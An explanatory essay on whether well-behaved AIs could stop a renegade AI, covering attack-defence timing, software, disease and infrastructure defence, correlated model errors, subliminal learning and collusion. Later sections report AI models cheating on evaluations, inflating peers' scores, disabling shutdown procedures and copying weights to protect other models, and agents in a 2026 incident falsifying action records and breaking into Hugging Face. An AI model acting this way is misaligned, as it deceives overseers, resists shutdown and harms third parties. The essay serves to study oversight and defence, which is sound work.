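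The attack can come no earlier than TT + AT, and the defence will be ready at LT + TT + DT. The length of the take-off cancels out, so the defence arrives in time if

AT > LT + DT.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, a defender with a lag of 15 days will be ready on day 18. With a lag of 28 days, it will be ready on day 31, a day too late. If the defence takes longer to prepare than the attack, the defender loses even with no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence comes too late.

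The condition is easier to meet when the defender is ahead. The defence then arrives in time if DT is less than AT + LT, where LT is now the attacker's lag. A defence that took 100 days could stop a 30-day attack if the defender led by more than 70 days. A renegade built from a downloadable model might well be that far behind, but one that escaped from a leading laboratory could be ahead of almost everyone.

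Slowing both attack and defence can help the defender too. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag before the defence starts is 51. The attack would finish a day before the defence was ready. If a shortage of computing power made attack and defence each take 50% longer but left the lag unchanged, the attack would take 150 days and the defence would be ready after 126. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this example to argue for limiting AIs' access to resources.

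An AI that could win might still decide not to attack, because it wouldn't know these times exactly. If it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40, it will attack when it thinks its chance of winning is above one in three. If other AIs would punish a failed attack so severely that failure is worth 0, it needs a chance above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an AI in the lead to attack unless failure would leave it much worse off. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead should be more cautious, since a stronger rival could strike while it was still preparing. Having many rivals should also discourage it, because it would have to defeat them all.

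In the model, there is only one round and a completed defence works perfectly. Real defences wear out, and a renegade could try again with a different attack. On the other hand, people can begin some defences long before an AI escapes, and in the model this helps only if it lowers DT. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think their model suits conflicts between AIs better than a conflict between AIs and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war.

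### Could one invention defeat every defence?

Some technologies might have no defence that anyone could build in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

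Nick Bostrom imagines that making a nuclear bomb required only glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to persuade other physicists not to publish anything that could lead to it. Few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have spread the dangerous idea. Governments might have closed physics departments, but some of the banned physicists would have worked out the reason. Once people began blowing up cities, governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and this is largely why only nine states have them.

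Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

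Bostrom says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. A vulnerability can close if people invent an affordable protection. If they can't, he thinks a general solution would require much stronger global governance and constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps in place before anyone makes the dangerous invention. Background checks, licences for laboratories and control of certain equipment could give partial protection.

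Renegades would make such a world more dangerous by adding agents whose motives might be unlike any human's. An AI that didn't need food or clean air could also use weapons that most human attackers would avoid to protect themselves.

Hanson, who wants law rather than shared values to restrain AIs, replied in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, poisons, germs or computer hacking, though people often say they can. He also worried that policies designed around very unlikely disasters might be bad. His point about trends gives good reason to doubt that the world has been steadily growing more vulnerable, but a single black ball could still appear without any trend before it.

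There is a similar disagreement about the history of war. Tabarrok used a graph of deaths in conflict to argue that new technology seldom changes the balance between attack and defence much. In response, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the lack of a clear long-run trend is interesting but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model that shows why, in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on weapons and their wars are large. Deaths could therefore fall even as attack became easier.

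### If the defenders have strong AI too

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, describes an AI so far ahead that nobody can stop it from killing almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts most of the scenario's assumptions for the sake of argument, but thinks it makes the leading AI enormously powerful while leaving everyone else's defences roughly as they are, even though it has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

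Buterin thinks an AI that already had a strong position could be deterred if its attack would probably fail in part, because it would be risking what it had. He doesn't claim that people would win easily. He says the defences would work under three conditions: local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. People could resist persuasion by using AIs that ran on their own devices and were loyal to them, though he thinks it would be enough at first for politicians, officials and a few company staff to have them.

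Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He means that people should make the world harder to damage instead of relying on one dominant power to catch every threat. A powerful AI might take over a central security system and use it to attack. He therefore sees extra danger in racing to build one dominant AI and in keeping advanced AI from everyone else, though he still favours slowing down superintelligence.

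In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, answered that nobody in its disastrous ending knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agreed that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack. But he feared that a defender six months behind would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI would think of something the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that.

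Tom Davidson disagreed in the same discussion. He thought the need to build physical infrastructure would delay an AI takeover for years, so a six-month lag seemed acceptable. In terms of the three-times model, he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the attack time. If a renegade must first spend two years building factories, a defender six months behind has another 18 months to prepare, but if the renegade can win within a few weeks using existing computers and equipment, the defender is too late.

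The commenter abramdemski raised the possibility that the best AIs would all be on the same side, and could quietly fail to invent whatever would stop them. Davidson suggested asking an AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and comparing them with a list from human experts, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's staff could agree on what such an omission meant. An AI could work visibly on many useful defences and leave out only the few that mattered.

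Yudkowsky asked why no company had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by other AIs. If people don't defend against harms they can already see, better AI may not lead them to defend against harms they can only predict. Kokotajlo also questioned the sheep and wolves comparison, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour. He thought it best to decide case by case.

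### What well-behaved AIs would be allowed to do

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives four main reasons why even powerful good AIs could fail.

- Attack may be much easier than defence.
- People may not trust a good AI enough to let it do what is necessary. A government might, for example, refuse to give any AI control of its power grid, even to protect it.
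- The good AIs may lack the resources they need.
- They may have to stop people from creating dangerous AIs in the first place, which could mean interfering with laboratories that haven't yet done any harm.

Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. That leaves three extreme options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence. They could rely on friendly AIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people couldn't correct them or switch them off. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AI had already caused a catastrophe. He considers each unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively and a mistake could be disastrous.

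This is a serious challenge to Barak, because three of Byrnes's four reasons would apply even if well-behaved AIs had most of the world's computing power. But the case for extreme measures depends on how badly the ordinary ones fail. If a renegade needed years to become dangerous, better security and cooperation between governments might be enough to stop it.

A well-behaved defending AI also has to obey the law, while a renegade can copy itself to any server it breaks into and pay people with stolen money. What the defender may do depends on whom it works for. An AI at a private security company can protect its clients' computers but usually can't enter anyone else's. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it illegal to break into a computer, even to pursue a hacker. A police AI has wider powers, but normally needs evidence of a crime and has to stay within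 its own country. Armies and intelligence agencies can act abroad, though another government might treat this as an act of war.

Defence also depends on whether the dangerous AI's owner cooperates. If the owner has lost control and wants help, defenders can act with permission. If the owner thinks the AI is harmless, or wants it to take power, defenders may need a court order. And if an AI could gain control through lawful purchases and persuasion alone, even the police might have no grounds to stop it until it was too late.

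Courts and governments can relax the legal limits on defenders. In April 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking the owners first. Defenders can also use courts, public money and the help of internet companies, which a renegade can get only by deception. Defenders could respond faster if governments prepared legal powers in advance. If a case has to go through courts in several countries, the attack may be over before defenders have permission to respond.

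### One failure can be enough

Security experts often recommend several imperfect layers of defence. If three independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand will get past all three. But the layers have to protect against the same attack, so three layers of computer security would not help to stop a disease.

If success in any one field would be enough for a renegade AI to take over, it can choose the field where people are weakest, however good their defences are elsewhere. It might also use success in one field to weaken defences in others, for example by cutting off the electricity that laboratories need to make vaccines. Well-behaved AIs therefore have to keep up in every field that could decide the conflict, and the evidence on whether they can differs a good deal between fields.

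### Software

Defence has its best long-term prospects in software. Buterin expects that developers will eventually use AI to find every serious flaw in a program before they release it. He makes exceptions for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want, and for software whose security matters less. But he thinks a civilisation with superintelligence should be able to secure the systems that keep people alive.

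Defenders can use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Such a proof is better than a long search that finds nothing, because it rules out a whole class of flaws at once. But verifying software by hand is extremely slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, so AI would have to do much of the work to protect most software this way.

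A proof rules out only the flaws it covers, though. Proving that a program can't crash with a memory error wouldn't stop a renegade from tricking an employee into handing over a password. The program also has to run on trustworthy hardware, and Buterin thinks manufacturers will have to make critical components in a way that lets people verify them.

Software could become less safe before it becomes safer. Buterin accepts that, in the short term, if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, they could find many flaws. His optimism depends on developers having similar AIs and using them before they release new code. Programs already in use would stay exposed until somebody checked them.

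The model of zero days also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they found every flaw in a program but fixed only half, a renegade that found 100 of those flaws could still use about 50.

If AI makes flaws much easier to find, fixing them could become the slowest step. Someone has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything and get users to install it. AIs can help with all of this, if maintainers trust them to change the code. Releasing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw, then look for computers that haven't installed it.

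Organisations slowest to install fixes may be the most exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that greater investment can favour defenders only if organisations make it. Leading technology companies have begun to invest in AI for defence, but many other organisations are much further behind. Even if average security improved a great deal, a renegade looking for computing power or money could avoid the best-defended companies and break into others.

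### Disease

Defenders are in a much weaker position against a new infectious disease, because infections can multiply while people work on a response. If cases double every three days, one infection becomes about a thousand in 30 days, a million in 60 and a billion in 90. Nobody has ever produced a new vaccine nearly that fast. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later.

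AI might speed up vaccine development less than it seems. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing. An AI that could design a vaccine in a minute would save only those few days, unless it also sped up trials and production. Governments and vaccine developers have set a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that would be too slow against a disease that spread unchecked, with cases doubling every three days.

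Slowing the spread therefore helps more at first than getting a vaccine sooner. Suppose people detect an outbreak at 1,000 infections and take measures that make infections double every 30 days instead of every three. When the vaccine arrives 100 days later, infections will have reached about 10,000. If people detect the outbreak at a million infections, the same measures lead to about ten million. Earlier detection helps most when people can act on it immediately.

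Buterin estimates that measures already under development could do even better. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of four, telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a factor of three, and strengthening the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out. These measures don't depend on knowing which disease is coming, so people can put them in place years in advance.

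The result depends on how many people are protected. If only half of transmission happens in places with cleaner air, cleaner air reduces total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four. The measures combined then reduce transmission about seven-fold, so each person with measles still infects about two others and the disease keeps spreading. A deliberate attacker could also look for places that lack protection. Buterin acknowledges that a war fought with engineered diseases would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and that his argument doesn't cover every biological threat.

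Well-behaved AIs could run the laboratories and watch for new diseases, but people would still have to accept tests, treatments and air filters in their homes and workplaces. Arranging these often takes longer than the science.

### Power, water and other physical systems

Defending power stations, water works and factories involves the problems of both software and physical defence. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but damaged equipment has to be physically replaced, which can take more than a year for a large electrical transformer.

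Older equipment can help defenders. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand at the substations. A fully automated grid would have been harder to recover if its operators had lost control of the computers. Manual switches, spare parts and local generators are cheap compared with a national blackout, and they are useful even if nobody can predict how the next attack will happen.

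If a single missile or drone can disable a substation, a defence that stops 95 out of 100 may still fail, because five get through. People can't surround every substation with defensive drones, so they may do better to spread out supplies and make repairs faster. Some attacks will still succeed, but the aim is to keep any of them from being decisive.

The slowness of physical work can also protect people. A renegade that destroyed the power grid early would cut off the electricity its own computers needed. To keep running without people, it would first have to secure power stations, mines, chip factories and enough robots to run them. Most of these are hard to hide, so defenders would have time to notice and respond. This delay wouldn't help against a renegade that would attack even if it was unlikely to survive, or one that people supplied with electricity because they still thought it was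 working for them.

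## Whether AIs built alike fail alike or collude

Several imperfect layers of defence work well together only if they fail independently. The same is true of a population of AIs that people expect to notice and stop a renegade. Having many AIs adds little protection if they all have the same blind spot, and none if they side with the renegade.

### Ten AIs with one blind spot

Suppose ten AIs monitor another AI for plans to escape, and each misses 10% of such plans. If they err independently, all ten will miss the same plan only once in ten billion cases. But if a shared flaw makes all ten miss the same 1% of plans, the joint miss rate rises to about 1%, a hundred million times higher. Two AIs that err independently would do as well as these ten, and adding 90 more AIs with the same flaw would leave the rate at about 1%.

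Even the 1% figure holds only if the renegade doesn't know about the flaw. If it does know, it can limit itself to plans of the kind that all ten AIs miss.

A shared cause also affects how many AIs go wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 AIs has a 1% chance of becoming a renegade. If the chances are independent, about ten of them will, and hardly ever more than 20, so the others will far outnumber them. If the whole risk comes from one fault that they all share, there is a 99% chance of no renegades and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten either way, but with the shared fault, no other AIs are left to fight the renegades if there are any. Barak's argument about relative power therefore depends on AIs failing independently as well as rarely.

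Copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever misleads one will usually mislead the rest, unless their users have given them different instructions or information. Models from different companies can also share flaws, because the companies use much of the same public text and similar training methods, and sometimes train one model on the output of another.

### How often models make the same mistakes

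*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another set of results, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

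Some agreement on wrong answers is expected, because some are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. This may be partly because good models eliminate the silly answers and are left with the same tempting one, a possibility that the researchers' measure doesn't rule out.

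Models from different companies don't always differ much. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used AI models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With the AI models, about 20% got none, roughly what you would expect from only five or six independent firms. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some applicants were unsuitable and every firm was right to reject them.

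Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity with the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and complete agreement, and κ is 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

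Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish what caused the rest. All the models were available by early 2025, so the trend is a reason to worry about today's leading models, but the study did not test them.

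In a second experiment, which is closer to the job of watching for renegades, nine models judged answers by 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers as right and 67% of those from a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge that would have made the same mistake can't recognise it, so an AI is likely to be too lenient when it checks the work of an AI like itself.

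Neither study asked models to look for dangerous plans. A multiple-choice question allows one attempt, whereas an AI that suspected a renegade could gather more evidence or ask for help. But a shared blind spot does the most harm when it keeps the AI from suspecting anything in the first place.

Using a variety of AIs can reduce shared failures, but it can also reduce accuracy. In the simulated job market, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though these were more alike than models chosen at random. Suppose five strong AIs each miss 10% of a renegade's plans and share a flaw that hides 1% of plans from all of them, while five weaker AIs each miss half but make independent mistakes. All five strong AIs would miss about 1% of plans, and all five weaker ones would miss about 3%. The weaker group is better only if the shared flaw hides more than about 3% of plans,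 and people may not know how many it hides.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep some variety among models. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, the strong models improved most on tasks where they and their weaker teachers had made different mistakes.

### Faults that pass from one model to another

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a common way to compress and adapt models. The student can pick up any fault that appears in the text it learns from. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that it can also pick up traits of the teacher that do not appear in the text. They called this subliminal learning.

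In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw out answers that contain anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to choose a cat when they ask for its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this effect was fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of weights added to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. With one LoRA setting, the student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after. The rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen during training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

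But in a later study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found a much weaker effect when the teacher and student came from different models. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
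|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia model | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Other researchers found no transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The two results are compatible, because Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for any effect.

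*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the same process can give students more important traits than a harmless liking for wolves, including abilities and backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In one test, a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student built on a different model gained nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

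Removing suspicious text from the training data may not be enough to stop this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. In the Pythia models, the random lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the effect.

Subliminal learning therefore increases the risk mainly within a family of models. If a company used one of its models to train others built from the same base, a hidden fault might spread to all of them, including the ones the company used to monitor the rest. When a model learns from another company's model, the faults it picks up are more likely to be ones that people could have found by reading the training text.

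### Why varied training might not produce varied AIs

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning to suggest that companies can train their models on very different tasks and still end up with similar AIs. In the model, more varied training makes an AI more likely to learn to aim at reward itself.

Suppose a developer divides training equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind earns reward in 1% of the training, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants and providing it, can earn reward in all of it. Adding more kinds of task reduces the trick's share but not that of reward-seeking. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Two companies could therefore train on entirely different tasks and both produce reward-seeking AIs.

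The habit could make their AIs unreliable in the same way, but it wouldn't make them allies, since each would care about its own reward. If an AI's reward for inspecting another AI depended only on whether its report looked thorough, it might write a convincing report without doing the inspection, and a second inspector from another company might do the same.

Tests suggest that a willingness to cheat is widespread among AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

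These results don't show whether models cheat on the same occasions, which matters if one is supposed to catch the other. Suppose two models each cheat 14% of the time. Both will cheat on about 2% of occasions if they cheat independently, but on 14% if they always cheat on the same ones. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to compare the models' behaviour scenario by scenario, as Kim and colleagues did with wrong answers.

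### Whether different AIs would conspire

AIs that make completely independent mistakes could still collude against people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent this. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that superintelligent systems could check each other even if nobody trusted any one of them. He defended the idea in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, and adapted the original argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

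Drexler imagines several AIs proposing answers or plans while others look for faults in the proposals. People choose which plans to use, and other AIs carry them out and monitor the results. He lists conditions that make collusion in such a system easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| It needs only a few AIs | It needs many AIs |
| It can succeed without everyone | A single holdout can ruin it |
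| The AIs have similar histories and aims | They differ, and some have the job of criticising others |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information passes only through a few channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each handles one problem at a time, without memory of earlier ones |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

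Drexler points out that developers would want most of the conditions on the right anyway, because several competing proposals tend to produce a better answer and varied critics find more mistakes.

A simple example shows why involving more AIs might make collusion less likely. Suppose an AI values a successful conspiracy at 50, honest work at 10 and an exposed conspiracy at 0. With one partner, it should join if it thinks the partner is more than 20% likely to join too. With 19 partners, any of which could expose the conspiracy, it should join only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that all 19 will join. If it treats their choices as independent, each has to be about 92% likely to join.

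Yudkowsky replied that much smarter AIs could be that confident about each other. If 20 superintelligences would all do better by cooperating, he saw "a certain hubris" in expecting people to prevent it. Each could consider the range of AIs it might be dealing with, predict how they would reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. They might not need to exchange messages, so limiting communication wouldn't necessarily stop them.

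Yudkowsky's case is easier to make when the AIs are copies of one model. A copy that decides to join can expect the other 19 to do the same, so the 92% threshold, which assumes independent choices, no longer applies. The researcher Adam Jermyn told Drexler that he thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and that nobody knew how to prevent it. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler accepted that copies need careful treatment, since they will give the same deceptive answer to the same question. His remedy is to count any number of copies as one source of information and have different systems check them.

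The AIs wouldn't need similar goals to conspire. Suppose two AIs each want the whole world for a different purpose, and people may switch both of them off. If they defeated people together and then tossed a coin for the world, each would have a 50% chance of getting it, which may be much better than its current prospects. When another participant suggested giving some AIs the opposite goals to others, Yudkowsky agreed that exactly opposite goals might work, but thought this would require far more control over AIs' goals than developers have.

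The same participant argued that two AIs with unrelated goals have no special reason to side with each other against humanity, and that if even some AIs were partly aligned, they might form an alliance with people that others would want to join. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could predict each other well enough to make an agreement, but people couldn't predict the AIs well enough to take part. If people could, he added, they wouldn't need to set AIs against each other, because they could build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

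Drexler considered most of these objections irrelevant because he claimed only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, which isn't refuted by finding others that wouldn't. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful because developers need to know which arrangements are likely to work. Yudkowsky conceded that weaker AIs might well fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could help people design and test defences in the meantime.

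Much of this dispute depends on how well AIs can predict one another, which nobody has yet measured in superintelligences. Drexler's argument also depends on where the AIs are. Inside a laboratory or government agency, the people in charge can decide what each AI sees, remembers and is rewarded for. But most of the AIs meant to contain a renegade would operate outside such institutions, where they could trade, talk and build a shared history. Most of the conditions that make collusion easier would then hold, and OpenAI's agents had already communicated with each other without permission during the July 2026 break-in. People could still penalise collusion or reward AIs for reporting it, but they couldn't rely on keeping AIs apart.

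### Models that protect other models

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published experiments on whether AI models would protect each other from being shut down. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. In scenarios like this, following the order would shut down another AI.

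According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model in the study sometimes acted to protect itself or another model. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one company or country. Some models gave failing AIs higher scores to keep them from being shut down. Others disabled shutdown procedures or copied an AI's weights to another server. Fortune (2026) reported that a model might inflate another's scores only when it thought people weren't watching. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist involved in the work, said the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting other models.

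The researchers don't know why this happens. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), they suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, including strangers. They also suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, places the behaviour third in a sequence, after resisting changes to one's own goals and resorting to blackmail when threatened with replacement. The sequence organises the findings but doesn't show that models will pass from one stage to the next.

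In these experiments, one model helped another without any apparent promise of help in return, so they don't show AIs conspiring, which would involve each side expecting something from the other. In one respect, this is more awkward for Drexler's approach than a conspiracy would be. If models all learn from human writing to protect other AIs, they may do so without needing to communicate, recognise an opportunity for mutual gain or predict what anyone else will do. The tendency would be another shared flaw, and adding models from more companies might not remove it.

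It is less clear that models would protect a renegade doing serious harm. The scenarios used fictional companies, and an AI due for deletion because of poor scores may seem more deserving of protection than one attacking hospitals. A reluctance to harm others might even lead models to act against the renegade. Developers could also train models to carry out a legitimate shutdown, though they would have to check that the models did so even when the models thought nobody was watching.

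Drexler's idea of giving each AI only the information it needs could solve part of the problem. An AI that grades another's work doesn't need to know that a low score will lead to a shutdown, and without that knowledge it has no reason to inflate the score to protect the other AI. This wouldn't work for an AI sent to shut down a renegade, because it has to know that it is shutting down another AI.

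## What about 1,200 AI agents did when they could talk to each other

The experiments on whether models protect each other used fictional companies and a few models at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally produced a much larger case when about 1,200 of its agents found a way to talk to each other during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Any of the others could have objected, so the incident is useful evidence on whether AIs police each other without being told to.

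METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI each published an account on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's own account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could cover and could redact their report, but the investigators stand by its conclusions.

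### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an AI must use a specific flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI turned off many of its usual safeguards to find out what its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes without internet access and intended them to work alone.

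Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test included 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents' isolation failed because they shared a service for installing software, where each could see traces of the others and leave text for them to find. OpenAI traced this use of the service back to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking for a missing file. One team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the staff who dealt with a crash of the service in early July didn't realise how important the activity was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By then, training had made the model that later led the attack more likely to leave messages, so erasing the old ones didn't stop its agents from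 writing more.

### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July an agent decided its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became their message board. They soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI's version didn't do. So hundreds of agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and find out how the scorer worked.

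On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online. Early the next morning it discovered how to make the company's servers release private data, and another agent posted a working copy of the method. Other agents then gained control of some servers and moved deeper into the company's systems. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR's investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked the affected credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

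Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that broke in were more interested in the scorer than in solutions to the test. They had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check its work in detail. The Decoder and others had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
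|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The main reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

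### How the agents recruited each other

Agents needed little persuasion to use the board. They often understood short, cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

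One agent with an unusually large budget for its task became a coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR's investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. It played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had its own coordinators. Most agents seem to have joined the attack because it looked promising, without waiting for an assignment.

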